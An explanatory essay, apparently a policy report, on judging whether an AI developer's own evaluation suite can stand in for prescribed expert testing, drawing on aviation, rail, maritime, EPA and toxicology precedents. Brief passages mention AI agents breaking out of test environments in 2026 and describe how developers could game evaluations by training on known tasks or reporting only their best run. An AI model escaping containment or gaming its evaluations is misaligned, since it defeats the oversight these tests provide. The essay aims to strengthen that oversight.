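The service record is the strongest of the four. With no events in 480 million hours, the true rate is probably below about one in 160 million hours (the usual 95% upper limit is three divided by the number of hours). This assumes that pilots report every mix-up, but they probably don't report those they correct immediately. The memorandum also gives no figures for aircraft that have the lever where the rule requires it. The record is therefore evidence that Boeing's layout is safe, but not that it is as safe as the prescribed one. But if serious mix-ups are that rare, a difference between the layouts would hardly matter.

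The argument about the displays was weaker, and the memorandum attributes it to Boeing. In its own closing explanation, the FAA relied on the separation, the different movements and the service record. It added that pilots trained on other Boeing aircraft already knew the arrangement. Moving the lever to comply with the rule might even have led them to make mistakes.

### A slower slide and a faster exit

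The FAA's *Equivalent Level of Safety Finding for Escape Slide Inflation Times* (2005) describes another Boeing request, which concerned a numerical limit. The rules once allowed an escape slide 10 seconds to inflate, but the FAA later cut this to six seconds for nearly all exits. Boeing wanted to equip the 787 with slides similar to the 777's, and these might not meet the new limit. The agency had already accepted slower slides on newer versions of the 767 and 777, in issue papers dated 1998 and 2001.

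The FAA agreed again, on condition that the door was open and the slide ready within 10 seconds of someone operating the door. The ordinary rules allowed 10 seconds to open the door and another six for the slide, so passengers on a compliant aircraft could wait 16 seconds if the two steps ran one after the other. On the 787 they would wait at most 10 seconds, even if the slide took seven. Boeing had to demonstrate this in repeated tests during certification.

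Boeing had a commercial reason to keep its existing type of slide, but this didn't matter much to the outcome because both requirements could be expressed in seconds until people could leave, and anyone with a stopwatch could check the result. The overnight suite and the experts' testing have no common measure like this. If the suite makes ten times as many attempts as the experts but each attempt is less skilful, a reviewer has no agreed way to weigh the number of attempts against the skill of each.

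### Replacing an engine test

The closest precedent for an AI developer's request is a long effort to replace an engine test. Since 1957, US rules have required a 150-hour endurance test in 25 blocks of six hours, much of it at the engine's maximum speed and temperature. *Alternate Test to 14CFR33.87 Endurance Test* (2017), a report to the FAA's rulemaking advisory committee (ARAC), explains that modern engines can't complete this test without substantial modifications. The tested engine therefore differs from the one airlines will fly.

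Industry associations proposed replacing the old test with repeated cycles meant to reproduce the wear of airline service more quickly. American, European and Canadian regulators accepted that the old test no longer dealt adequately with modern engines, but they rejected the proposal because it did not sufficiently fulfil the purpose of the rule. Similarly, an AI developer can be right that a prescribed evaluation is out of date and still offer a poor replacement.

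A working group of manufacturers and regulators then spent three years developing another test. The group compared the severity of the two tests using *creep*, the gradual stretching of hot metal under load, in the turbine parts whose life is most critical. Creep depends on how long a part runs, how hot it gets and how fast it spins. The manufacturer works out the worst conditions the engine will meet in service, then runs enough cycles to use up as much of the critical parts' life as the original rule was meant to. The new test takes more hours and usually more cycles than the old one, but most of it can be run on an unmodified engine. It also keeps many of the old requirements, such as those for engine starts and hot oil.

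The group had no dissenting members, but the process was slow. The FAA assigned the task in January 2014, accepted the report in 2018, and asked for clarification in March 2020 (FAA, 2020). The advisory committee accepted a revised version in June 2021 (ARAC, *Engine Harmonization Working Group*, 2021). After more than seven years, the new test was still a recommendation. Such a slow process wouldn't work for AI evaluation, since developers replace their models far more often than manufacturers replace engine designs. AI evaluation also has no equivalent of creep, a physical quantity that engineers can calculate for both engine tests.

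### Other ways to correct a known defect

Alternative methods of compliance (AMOCs) apply to aircraft already in service. According to the eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, the FAA issues a directive when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and expects the condition to exist or develop in others of the same design. Owners must then carry out any inspections or repairs the directive specifies and follow any restrictions. Under section 39.19, anyone may propose a different way of dealing with the condition, or a different deadline, if the proposal "provides an acceptable level of safety". The manager of the responsible FAA office must approve the alternative before anyone may use it.

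The FAA's *Alternative Methods of Compliance (AMOC)* (2026), an order to its staff, lists common reasons for requesting an alternative. An earlier repair may make the prescribed inspection impossible, the airline may have found a better fix, or the directive may contain a mistake. An airline normally sends its proposal through its principal inspector, the FAA official who oversees the airline. The inspector may comment on the proposal, for example on whether the airline can carry out the work reliably, but cannot approve it.

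The responsible office then assigns an evaluator, who may be a safety engineer, a flight test engineer or a pilot. The evaluator reviews the applicant's data and the information that led the FAA to issue the directive, such as its risk analysis, and decides "using best engineering judgment". The order doesn't prescribe a formula or a statistical test. Evaluators can consult specialists and ask for missing data, and they must give the applicant a chance to correct a deficiency before refusing the proposal.

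The regulator must answer a proposed alternative in writing. An approval identifies which aircraft and which paragraphs of the directive it covers, the data behind the decision, and any restrictions. The rest of the directive still applies. If the alternative depends on one airline's facilities, procedures or training, the approval doesn't pass to the aircraft's next owner.

The FAA also authorises some engineers and organisations in the industry to approve AMOCs without further FAA approval. They may do so only to restore the aircraft to its certification standard or to other "known, defined, and published standards". This covers certain structural repairs, changes to inspections after a repair, and minor deviations unrelated to the unsafe condition. For example, if the position of a bracket causes the unsafe condition, these engineers and organisations can't excuse an airline from moving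 it.

Company staff thus check a repair against an existing standard, while the FAA makes the harder judgement about what is safe enough. By the same logic, an AI developer's staff might approve a change to the software that records test results, but they should not approve replacing expert testing with an automated suite, because nobody has published a standard for the suite to meet.

### An acceptable level of safety

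Section 39.19 requires an *acceptable* level of safety, while the rule for new designs requires an *equivalent* one. Suppose a directive requires an inspection within 500 flights and an airline asks for 600. The extra 100 flights add some risk, so the later deadline is not equivalent, but the FAA can still approve it if the risk over 600 flights remains acceptable. Conversely, if the directive's own repair turned out not to work, an equally ineffective alternative would be equivalent but not acceptable.

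With an acceptability test, the reviewer doesn't have to measure the prescribed method, which helps when that method is poor or unstudied. But the reviewer does need an independent view of how much risk to tolerate. The FAA starts with one in AMOC cases, because it has already analysed a specific defect and decided that it needs correcting.

"Adequate" in the AI Act works much like "acceptable", but the Commission has not published a level of tolerable risk for each danger. A developer can therefore argue for whatever level its own test supports, so comparison with the Code of Practice is the more reliable check.

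### The MD-80 groundings

In April 2008 American Airlines cancelled more than 3,000 flights so that it could reinspect and correct its MD-80 aircraft. FAA inspectors had found that wiring in the wheel wells did not match the instructions in a directive intended to prevent damaged wires from starting a fire. Many of the faults were in details such as the spacing of the ties that held the wires. But each flight of an aircraft that doesn't meet a directive is a violation. An airline must get an alternative method of compliance (AMOC) approved before it relies on it, and can't defend itself by arguing afterwards that its own installation was just as safe.

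Reviews followed, and a joint committee of the FAA and industry worked on improvements to the system of directives, including marking the steps in a manufacturer's instructions that are "required for compliance". Under the FAA's 2026 order, if an AMOC relies on instructions marked in this way, an airline needs another AMOC to depart from a marked step or from a figure identified in it. The airline may carry out unmarked steps differently, using accepted methods, as long as it can still complete the marked ones and return the aircraft to an airworthy condition. The order also has a procedure for urgent requests outside office hours, when an aircraft may be stuck on the ground.

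Marking the essential steps reduces the number of requests without weakening the part of the directive that protects people. The FAA similarly asked an advisory working group to reduce the need for alternative methods of compliance (AMOCs) while keeping at least the same level of safety. A rule that prescribed 20 days of expert testing for AI models could mark the experts' independence and their access to the model as essential, and leave the choice of testing software open. Otherwise reviewers would spend their time on trivial substitutions, and developers could break the rule by making changes that don't reduce safety.

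### What carries over to AI evaluation

Aviation reviewers usually start from a hazard they understand, such as a pilot pulling the wrong lever or passengers waiting too long at a door. AI evaluators only partly understand the hazards they test for. Regulators have named the main dangers, and for some of them testers can observe most of the dangerous act, as when a model breaks into a practice network. For biological weapons, testers can measure what a model knows or how much it helps people with related tasks, but the steps from there to an actual attack are uncertain. Loss of control is even harder to evaluate because experts disagree about how it would happen.

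The purpose of each rule also has to be clear. Nobody had stated the purpose of the flap lever rule, but the hazard was so simple that the FAA could infer it from one sentence. Inferring the purpose would be much harder for a rule requiring 20 days of expert testing, which might be meant to find unexpected skills, to imitate a determined attacker, or to have someone other than the developer examine the model. A substitute could serve one of these purposes and fail the others. Regulators could prevent much of this confusion by writing down each rule's purpose.

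When an aircraft has a novel feature that the airworthiness standards do not adequately cover, the FAA writes *special conditions*, which are additional requirements for that design, and publishes them as a proposed rule. These conditions must provide the level of safety that the existing rules intended. A new AI capability with no settled test poses much the same problem. The reviewer would do better to define what the developer must show than to ask whether its test is equivalent to one designed for something else.

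Service experience is the weakest part of the evidence for AI models. Many people use them every day, which reveals a lot about common failures but little about rare and severe misuse, and people who misuse a model successfully have good reason to hide it. Boeing could also cite seven earlier aircraft because the levers worked nearly the same way on all of them. A new AI model may have dangerous skills that its predecessors lacked, so their safe record is much weaker evidence that the new model is safe.

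An evaluation method can build up its own service record, though, if developers keep the predictions they based on it and compare them with what happens after testing. A reviewer could start with the agents that broke out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, asking both companies which of their evaluations had indicated that the agents could do this. The reviewer could then give less weight to the evaluations that had indicated they could not.

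## What has to be equal

An alternative evaluation can match the prescribed one in its procedure, its purpose, its outcome or the total risk that remains, and the reviewer has to decide which of these must match. The overnight suite from the invented example involves no outside experts, so it fails if the procedure has to be the same, but it might pass if only the outcome does.

### Four possible yardsticks

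US nuclear rules often prescribe a procedure. Section 50.55a in the eCFR requires plant operators to inspect certain welds in a reactor's cooling system with ultrasound, covering essentially all of the required volume. They must use an encoded method, which records the probe's position along with its signal. An operator that inspects the welds in another way breaks the rule, however good its results, unless the regulator has authorised the alternative. A rule like this is easy to enforce, but on its own it leaves no room for equivalence claims.

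Ship safety rules give more weight to purpose. SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, allows some designs that depart from its detailed requirements. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, explains how governments should approve these designs in its *Guidelines for the Approval of Alternatives and Equivalents* (2013). The guidelines say surveyors should generally understand compliance as "compliance with the intent of regulations", not necessarily with their prescriptive content.

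France applies a test of purpose to methods of demonstrating safety, which is closer to what an AI developer would request. STRMTG, the French government's technical service for ski lifts, metros and trams, also covers automated road transport. Its *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) describes one way to demonstrate that an automated road transport system is safe. Companies may use another method if it has similar objectives and an approved outside body assesses it. The outside assessment is important because a shared purpose is little evidence that two methods are equivalent. For example, a five-question quiz and a month of laboratory studies could both aim to find out whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

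The IMO's main criterion is "safety equivalence", meaning that the alternative performs its safety functions at least as well as the requirement it replaces. The IMO therefore wants the safety level of the prescriptive requirement "made explicit". For the 20-day expert test, someone would have to give the experts reference cases and count how many they detect. If they detected 16 of 20 dangerous models, the suite would have to detect at least 16. The IMO's separate guidelines on fire safety, which the Dutch government publishes on overheid.nl, define a safety margin as an adjustment for uncertainty in the methods and assumptions behind the comparison. A reviewer with doubts about the reference cases might therefore ask for 17 or 18.

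Total risk is the broadest measure. The IMO gives the example of counting deaths from fire, collision and structural damage together. Comparing total risk leaves the designer the most freedom, but the reviewer needs to know how likely and how severe each kind of accident is.

### Permission without equality

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can authorise an alternative that isn't equal to the prescribed method by any of these measures. Section 50.55a(z) gives plant operators two grounds for proposing one. An operator can show that its alternative provides "an acceptable level of quality and safety", much as an airline does when it proposes another way to carry out an airworthiness directive. Or it can show that following the rule would cause it hardship without a large enough gain in quality and safety to compensate. On either ground, the NRC must authorise the alternative before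 the operator uses it.

Under the hardship ground, the NRC weighs the safety benefit of a requirement against the hardship of meeting it. Suppose a weld is in a highly radioactive area and a partial inspection has found no cracks. The operator could argue that a full inspection would expose workers to radiation and add very little to safety. The NRC could still authorise the partial inspection, even though it is somewhat worse than the full one.

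An AI developer could reasonably argue that repeating a 20-day expert test on a nearly unchanged model isn't worth the cost. The argument is much weaker for a new model, because nobody knows what the experts would find until they test it. The ordinary cost of expert testing can't count as hardship, because every developer bears it and the test would become optional. If the reviewer does grant permission because of cost, the decision should state that the extra testing wasn't worth its cost. It shouldn't call the developer's suite equivalent, because other developers will cite that as evidence that the suite works.

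### Choosing the reference

A company claiming that its system is as safe as an existing one has an incentive to compare it with one that isn't very safe. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which covers significant changes to railways, limits this choice. The company can show that a risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, by comparing its system with a *reference system*, or by estimating the risk directly. If it departs from a code, it must show at least the same level of safety.

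A reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use, and it must still qualify for approval today. Its functions, interfaces, operating conditions and environment must be similar to those of the new system. Where the two differ, the company has to show that the new system is at least as safe. If it can't, it must find additional safety measures for the differences.

The French rules for metros and trams are similar. Under STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), the reference system must have operated for at least two years without an accident or near-accident that revealed a safety defect. The company must also identify every relevant standard that has changed since the reference system was designed, and either meet the new version or justify the difference. STRMTG points out that a new system can't open merely because it is as safe as an unsatisfactory one.

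Prescribed AI evaluations need the same check, and they will go out of date faster than trams do. An expert test designed for models that answer questions may be nearly useless for agents that work for days on their own. A developer's suite could match that test perfectly and be just as useless. Before comparing the two, the reviewer should ask whether the prescribed test would still be good enough if someone proposed it today. If it wouldn't, the rule needs changing, and until then the reviewer has to judge the suite by what it can detect.

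### Hazard by hazard or overall

Under STRMTG's 2022 guide, a safety gain in one area can't always make up for a loss in another, though the French principle's name, "globally at least equivalent", suggests it can. The guide treats accidents that can hurt many people at once, such as derailments and fires, separately from accidents to individuals, so a tram designer can't offset a higher risk of derailment by lowering the risk of hitting pedestrians.

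The designer also cannot take credit for people who travel by tram instead of driving, although trams may well save lives this way. STRMTG argues that counting those lives would inevitably lower the safety of future systems, since almost any tram would look safe compared with road traffic. Similarly, an AI developer's claim that its model draws users away from a competitor's more dangerous one is no reason to accept a weaker test, even if the claim is true.

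Within these limits, STRMTG allows a strength in one part of the structure, or an operating measure such as extra maintenance, to offset a weakness in another part. The IMO says that governments should not normally let operating procedures replace safety features in a ship's design. The difference matters for a developer that offers lighter testing before release and closer monitoring afterwards. The developer can withdraw the model when monitoring reveals a problem if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it has published the model for anyone to download. The IMO's stricter approach makes more sense in the second case.

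A total can hide a loss, as a small example shows. Suppose the reviewer has 40 reference cases, all models known to be dangerous, half because they can hack and half because they can help with biological weapons. Both the outside experts and the overnight suite test all 40.

| Hazard | Dangerous models | Detected by experts | Detected by suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 20 | 12 | 19 |
| Biological weapons | 20 | 16 | 10 |
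| Total | 40 | 28 | 29 |

Overall, the suite judges one more model correctly than the experts do. But it misses ten of the models that can help with biological weapons, while the experts miss four.

The reviewer could try to correct the total by weighting the hazards, but the result would depend almost entirely on a weight that nobody can measure. Let *w* be the harm from missing a biological case, if missing a hacking case does a harm of 1. The total harm from misses is then 8 + 4*w* for the experts and 1 + 10*w* for the suite, so the suite is better only if *w* is below 7/6, or about 1.17. If missing a biological case is ten times as bad as missing a hacking case, the totals are 48 for the experts and 101 for the suite.

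The mix of reference cases also determines how much each type of case counts. With 40 hacking cases, 10 biological ones and the same detection rates, the suite would detect 43 of the 50 and the experts 32. A developer that chose the cases could produce a large lead without improving its suite.

Comparing hazard by hazard avoids these problems, but it can be too strict. A suite that detected all 20 hacking models and 15 of the 20 biological ones would fail if the experts had detected 16 of the biological ones. Failing it would be hard to defend, since a gap of one case could easily be luck. The problem grows as the reviewer divides the hazards into more categories. If two methods are equally good, and chance decides which does better on each of ten hazards, the suite will do better on all ten only about once in a thousand attempts (0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024). Each hazard therefore needs its own equivalence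 margin.

Margins that permit a small loss on each hazard can add up to a large loss overall. The European Commission's railway regulation addresses a similar problem. Companies may leave very small risks without further analysis only if those risks together don't exceed a defined proportion of the overall risk. A reviewer of an AI developer's claim could likewise allow a small loss on any one hazard and limit the total.

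It is probably most sensible to sort hazards into a few broad groups and allow compensation within a group but not between groups. A suite that is slightly worse at finding one kind of hacking skill could then pass if it is better at finding another, but better results on hacking could not make up for worse ones on biological weapons. Choosing the groups takes judgement, and experts disagree about how serious some AI hazards are. The IMO recognises this problem for the most novel ship designs, and suggests that all hazards may need examination in depth where nobody can credibly rank them.

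Evaluations also have an advantage over ships, because a reviewer can approve part of an evaluation. In the example, the reviewer could accept the suite for hacking and still require the experts for biological weapons. The developer would save some of the 20 days, and nobody would have to weigh the risk of hacking against the risk of a biological attack. But separate tests can miss dangers that arise from a combination of skills. STRMTG requires a demonstration for the whole transport system because parts that are safe individually may not work together safely. Someone would still have to test whether the model can, for example, hack into a laboratory's computers and then use the biological data it finds there.

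### What a prescribed evaluation does besides producing a score

Suppose the suite passes on every hazard, and its scores are within two points of the experts' on every model that both have tested. It may still be a poor replacement, because a prescribed evaluation has other functions:

- It makes developers comparable.
- It brings in someone independent.
- It is hard to tamper with.
- It leaves a record that others can check.
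- It can turn up problems that nobody was looking for.

A reviewer can tell which models are more dangerous when every developer's model goes through the same expert test, but not when each developer reports scores from its own suite. Even if one suite agrees with the experts, that shows nothing about the other suites. The European Commission's regulation requires a second assessor to accept an earlier safety assessment of a railway system only if the system will operate under the same conditions and the earlier assessment used equivalent criteria for acceptable risk. Developers' private suites would rarely meet that standard.

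The overnight suite also removes outsiders from the evaluation, since the developer writes the tasks, runs them and scores the answers. The railway regulation requires an independent assessment body to examine both how the company assessed the risk and what it concluded. The body may be part of the company, as long as it is independent and competent. National authorities can relax some of the requirements for assessors when other countries won't rely on the result, but not those for competence, independence or impartiality. The company makes the final decision, but it must justify in writing any part of the assessor's report that it rejects.

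A suite is easier to tamper with than outside experts' testing because the developer knows the tasks in advance and can train the model on them, perhaps without meaning to. The developer can also run the suite repeatedly and report only the best result. If random variation gives a dangerous model a one in ten chance of a reassuring score on each run, ten runs give it about a 65% chance of at least one (1 minus 0.9 to the tenth power). Outside experts can change their questions from day to day, and a developer can't secretly repeat 20 days of their work. For ships, the IMO recommends that a government representative attend the tests at appropriate stages.

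The suite may well leave a better record than the experts do. It can save every prompt, answer and score, and another evaluator can rerun it, whereas experts may leave only notes and a summary of their impressions. The IMO asks for results to be documented so that a third party can readily use them. A good suite could easily meet this standard if the developer hands over the tasks and scoring rules along with the scores.

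Finding unexpected problems is the hardest function to replace. An expert who notices a model behaving strangely can spend days finding out why, whereas a suite of fixed tasks measures only what its designers thought of. Reference cases don't reveal this weakness because they contain known dangers, so two methods can agree on all of them and still differ greatly in what else they would find. For most novel designs, the IMO requires a workshop where designers, engineers and people with operating experience identify hazards together. A developer could add AI agents that explore the model freely, but the reviewer would need evidence that they also find unexpected problems. One way to get it is to plant an odd behaviour in a model without telling the experts or the developer, then check whether each of them finds it.

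So the suite could reproduce the experts' scores almost exactly, keep a better record, and still lose the other four functions.

### When the list demands too much

A developer could fairly object that no alternative will ever pass such a list. In the prescribed test, independent people spend 20 days looking for anything suspicious, and only the same exercise would fully match that. The reviewer would in effect be requiring the prescribed procedure again, and developers would have no reason to invent better tests. The IMO begins its own guidelines with the concern that prescriptive rules can restrain innovation.

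Railway law restricts reviewers because of this concern. Assessors may not dictate which of the three ways of showing acceptable risk a company uses. When a company has followed the process and declared the risks under control, the national safety authority can't request additional checks or risk analyses unless it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. These restrictions are reasonable for railways, where an independent body has already examined the case and engineers have long experience of how trains fail. AI reviewers have much less to rely on, so similar restrictions would be premature.

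The objection is still right about how reviewers should use the list. They should compare the suite with what the expert test achieves, which may be less than its designers hoped. If the developer chooses and pays the experts, they may not be very independent. If the experts rarely write down what they tried, the suite doesn't need perfect records to be equivalent. Reviewers should also announce in advance which functions are essential, and let the developer fulfil them by other means. Independence, for example, requires someone other than the developer to control the test, but not necessarily for 20 days.

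In the invented example, the reviewer could accept the suite if an outside evaluator runs it, adds secret tasks, and then spends five days exploring the model freely. The secret tasks would make tampering harder, and using the same ones for every developer would also help the reviewer compare results. The developer would save about three-quarters of the time. Records of earlier 20-day tests could show whether five days are enough. The shorter period would lose little if the experts made most of their important discoveries in the first week, but it would miss the most useful part of the test if they made them in the third, after learning how the model behaves.

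## Testing whether two methods give the same answer

Suppose the reviewer decides that the overnight suite may replace the experts if its scores are close enough to theirs. The developer runs both evaluations on 12 versions of its models. On average, the suite scores a version 2 points lower than the experts do, and the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the gap is 5 points. The developer runs the usual statistical test, calculates it correctly, and finds "no significant difference", but this result doesn't justify its conclusion that the methods are equivalent.

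### Why "no significant difference" proves little

An ordinary significance test assumes that the two methods agree on average, then measures how surprising the data would be if they did. Let d̄ be the average difference, s the standard deviation of the differences and n the number of versions:

t = d̄ / (s/√n) = −2 / (5/√12) ≈ −1.39

If the methods agreed, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 19% of the time (p ≈ 0.19). Scientists usually call a difference significant only when that figure is below 5%. So the data are compatible both with perfect agreement and with a suite that scores models 4 points too low.

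Worse, this test gives developers a reason to test as few models as possible, because a real gap is less likely to be significant in a smaller sample. With only four versions and the same spread, the suite could score models 5 points low on average and the gap still wouldn't be significant (p ≈ 0.14).

### Testing against a margin

A better test assumes that the methods differ by too much and makes the data disprove it. It needs an equivalence margin, Δ. The standard version is the *two one-sided tests* procedure. The first test checks whether the data rule out a suite that scores Δ or more too low, and the second whether they rule out one that scores Δ or more too high:

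(d̄ + Δ) / (s/√n) > t₀.₉₅  and  (d̄ − Δ) / (s/√n) < −t₀.₉₅

Here t₀.₉₅ is a cut-off from statistical tables that depends on n and is about 1.80 for 12 versions. Both conditions must hold, which is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for the true average difference to lie between −Δ and +Δ. Drug regulators use this procedure for generic medicines. They usually require the interval for the ratio of the two drugs' levels in the blood to lie between 80% and 125%.

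A reviewer concerned only with safety may need just the first condition, because the dangerous error is a score that is too low. This is a *non-inferiority test*. The reviewer calculates a lower bound for the true average difference and accepts the claim only if the bound is above −Δ:

lower bound = d̄ − t₀.₉₅ × s/√n

Suppose the reviewer has set a margin of 4 points. With 12 versions the lower bound is −2 − 1.80 × 1.44, or about −4.6. The suite might be more than 4 points low, so the claim fails. With more versions and the same average and spread, it passes:

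| Versions tested | Ordinary test | Lower bound | Claim with a margin of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | p ≈ 0.19 | −4.6 | Fails |
| 24 | p ≈ 0.06 | −3.7 | Passes |
| 50 | p ≈ 0.007 | −3.2 | Passes |

With 50 versions, the ordinary test shows a clear difference and the claim still passes. The suite scores models lower than the experts do, but by less than the reviewer has decided to tolerate.

A good suite can still fail by chance. If it truly scores models 2 points low, a study of 24 versions has only about a 60% chance of passing, and the developer would need about 40 versions for an 80% chance. The developer should fix the number of versions beforehand, because adding more until the bound rises above −4 gives it many chances to pass and pushes the error rate above 5%.

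The formula also assumes that each version provides separate evidence. Twenty-four snapshots from one training run may be so similar that they provide little more evidence than one model. A reviewer should ask for models that differ in size, training and ability.

Even a valid pass applies only to the average difference. If the differences follow a bell curve with an average of −2 and a standard deviation of 5, about a third of versions will score more than 4 points low on the suite, and about one in 20 will score more than 10 points low. Each release decision concerns one model, so the reviewer also needs a limit on how much the differences vary.

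### Choosing the margin

With a margin of 5 points, the developer would have passed with 12 versions, so the reviewer needs a reason for the margin that doesn't depend on the suite.

The size of the difference to tolerate between two methods could depend on the decisions that use the score. If stricter safeguards begin at 50, a 4-point error may be tolerable if it would rarely change which safeguards a model needs. It isn't tolerable if many models score in the high forties, because the error could put them on the wrong side of 50.

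The margin should also reflect how much expert teams' results differ. If two teams testing the same model typically differ by 3 points, a margin of 1 would require more consistency from the suite than the prescribed evaluation has. But a reviewer shouldn't widen the margin to fit any amount of disagreement, because if the teams differ by 15 points, the prescribed evaluation is too unreliable to be much use for comparison.

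In drug trials where a new drug would replace an established one, the margin also has to be smaller than the established drug's advantage over a placebo, or a useless drug could pass. Similarly, suppose a trivial ten-minute quiz gives dangerous models scores 10 points lower than the experts do. With a margin of 10, a developer's evaluation could pass while protecting the public no better than the quiz, so the reviewer would need to set the margin well below 10.

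### How the EPA compares measurement methods

EPA's *Method 301* (2020) is the procedure for validating a substitute test for hazardous air pollutants. Testers judge the substitute by its bias and precision. An earlier version (2016) defines bias as systematic error and precision as random error. A bathroom scale that always shows 2 kg too much is biased, and one that shows a different weight each time you step on it is imprecise. The procedure dates from 1992, according to EPA (2018), and the agency wrote it for field tests of new methods.

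To compare a candidate with a validated method, testers sample the same gas with both at as nearly the same time and place as possible. They then apply a t-test to the paired differences to look for bias. For precision they compare the variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations:

F = (variance of the candidate) / (variance of the validated method)

If F is too large, the candidate is too erratic.

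The bias test begins as an ordinary significance test, so it has the weakness described above. With nine pairs of samples and differences whose standard deviation is 20% of the pollutant level, a bias must reach about 15% to be significant at the usual level. The precision test partly makes up for this, since a method noisy enough to hide a large bias is likely to fail it. To measure how much the overnight suite's results vary, a reviewer could have the developer run it several times on each model. Measuring how much the experts' results vary would cost far more, because someone would have to pay a second team to spend 20 days on the same model.

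Method 301 also lets testers add a known amount of a pollutant to a sample and measure how much of it the candidate method recovers. This tests the candidate's accuracy, not just its agreement with another method.

The EPA has a separate approval system for monitors of fine particles, which are small enough to travel deep into the lungs. In the reference method, staff collect particles on a filter for 24 hours and weigh the filter before and after, according to the state of Georgia's environmental agency (Georgia EPD, 2026). A *federal equivalent method* measures the same thing another way. Many states like automated equivalent methods because they need fewer staff visits and produce more data, according to an EPA fact sheet (2024).

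The comparison procedure is in Part 53, Subpart C, of the federal environmental regulations, which AAPCA (2026), an association of state air agencies, cites in its correspondence with the EPA. The applicant runs the candidate beside reference samplers and fits a straight line to the results:

candidate reading = a + b × reference reading

For automated monitors, the slope b must be between 0.9 and 1.1, the intercept a must be close to zero, and the readings must be highly correlated. Correlation alone is not enough, because a monitor that always showed twice the true level would have a perfect correlation but a slope of 2. A developer that reports only a high correlation between its suite's results and the experts' has therefore left out the slope and intercept, which matter most when results are compared with a fixed cut-off.

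### The Teledyne T640

An approved monitor can still give wrong readings. Teledyne's T640 estimates the mass of particles in the air from how they scatter light. The EPA approved it as an equivalent method in July 2016. States reported data from about 30 T640s in 2017 and about 400 in 2023 (EPA, 2024). Users liked the low maintenance and consistent readings.

Agencies that ran a T640 next to a reference sampler found early on that the T640 read about 20% higher, and more where there was smoke from fires. The EPA's goal for bias in these measurements is 10%. A 20% error can make an area that meets the legal limit appear to exceed it. The annual limit adopted in 2024 is 9 micrograms per cubic metre, and a monitor that reads 20% high would show a true level of 8 as 9.6.

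Teledyne developed a correction using data from sites that had both instruments. The EPA approved it in April 2023, and Teledyne released it as a software update that June. In 2024 the EPA also applied the correction to the hourly data in its database back to 2017, keeping the original readings available. States could ask to opt out for a site if they could show that its uncorrected data were better.

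The EPA (2024) explained in its replies to comments that the correction depends on temperature because the monitors' bias was larger below 20°C. A single percentage would therefore not have worked everywhere. Hanley (2023), of the EPA, expected nearly all sites to meet the bias goal after the update but warned that monitors at sites with heavy wood smoke might still read unacceptably high. The dispute continued in January 2026, when the NR3 Coalition (2026), a group concerned with air-quality rules, asked the EPA to warn states that a significant bias might remain.

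Equivalence probably holds only under conditions like those of the test. Light scattering depends on what the particles are made of, and a trial at a few sites can't include every kind of smoke and weather. Similarly, a suite that matches the experts on chatbots may score models too low when they work as agents with tools.

The EPA could find and fix the problem because reference samplers were still running beside the new monitors, and independent auditors were bringing their own. If every state had scrapped its samplers in 2017, nobody would have had anything to compare the T640 with. The error also made the air look dirtier than it was, so areas at risk of breaking the limit had a reason to complain, as a developer would if an evaluation suite overstated its models' risks.

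### Sensitivity and specificity

Paired scores show how far two methods disagree but not which one is right. For that, the reviewer needs reference cases, and two figures summarise how a method does on them:

sensitivity = dangerous cases detected / all dangerous cases

specificity = harmless cases cleared / all harmless cases

A reviewer needs both. A suite that called every model dangerous would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

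Toxicologists have the most developed rules for this kind of validation because they have spent decades replacing animal tests. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, sets common standards for chemical testing. Its *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* (2005) covers a test's *reliability* (whether it gives the same result when repeated, in the same laboratory and in others) and its *relevance* (whether it measures or predicts the harm of concern). A replacement must "meet or exceed" the performance of the old test.

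The guidance recommends that reference chemicals include strong, moderate, weak and harmless ones, from the classes that the test will later assess. Regulators should help to choose them, and a statistician should advise on how many to use. Someone outside the laboratory should normally code the samples so that the testers don't know what they are testing. If a new test closely resembles one that regulators have already accepted, its developers shouldn't add reference chemicals that they used to develop it.

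All these precautions apply to AI. For example, if a developer has adjusted its suite on the reference cases, a high score shows only that it adjusted the suite well. Kovatch reports in *Updates to OECD Guidance Document 34* (2024) that the OECD has agreed to revise the guidance. According to ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*, the revision will include clearer criteria for when a method is ready for validation.

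### Replacing guinea pigs with mice

The OECD guidance uses a test for skin allergy as one of its worked examples. For decades, laboratories exposed guinea pigs to a chemical, exposed them again later, and looked for red, swollen skin. This took about a month and depended on a technician's judgement. In 1997 scientists from Procter & Gamble, Unilever and Zeneca proposed a quicker test on mice. Laboratory staff apply the chemical to a mouse's ear and measure how fast cells multiply in the nearby lymph nodes. If the rate is at least three times that of untreated mice, the chemical counts as an allergen.

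The situation resembles that of the overnight suite, with companies offering a faster substitute for a slow test that relies on expert judgement. An independent panel reviewed the proposal, and its report is ICCVAM's *The Murine Local Lymph Node Assay* (1999) (ICCVAM is the US committee that coordinates federal reviews of new toxicity tests). For 126 chemicals the panel had results from both animals:

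| | Guinea pig test positive | Guinea pig test negative |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse test positive | 81 | 6 |
| Mouse test negative | 12 | 27 |

If the guinea pig results are treated as correct, the mouse test had a sensitivity of 87% (81 of 93) and a specificity of 82% (27 of 33). A reviewer with only those figures might have rejected it for missing 12 allergens. The panel also had human data, and the mouse test agreed with it for 72% of the 74 chemicals that had both mouse and human results. The standard guinea pig tests agreed with the human data for 72% of 57 chemicals. Neither test was very good at predicting which chemicals cause allergies in people, but the mouse test was about as good as the guinea pig tests.

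The panel unanimously recommended the mouse test as a replacement, provided that laboratories changed the protocol, for example by including a known allergen in every study and measuring each mouse separately. US agencies accepted the test in 1999.

The evidence had gaps that reviewers of AI evaluations should also expect to find. In the only blinded comparison between laboratories, four laboratories tested 25 chemicals, 20 of them coded, and disagreed on six. More blinded data existed, but the panel couldn't see them because they were proprietary. Weak allergens were under-represented, and the panel pointed out that a test does better in a trial of mainly strong allergens than in ordinary use. A trial of the overnight suite on blatantly dangerous models would likewise overstate how well it works in ordinary use.

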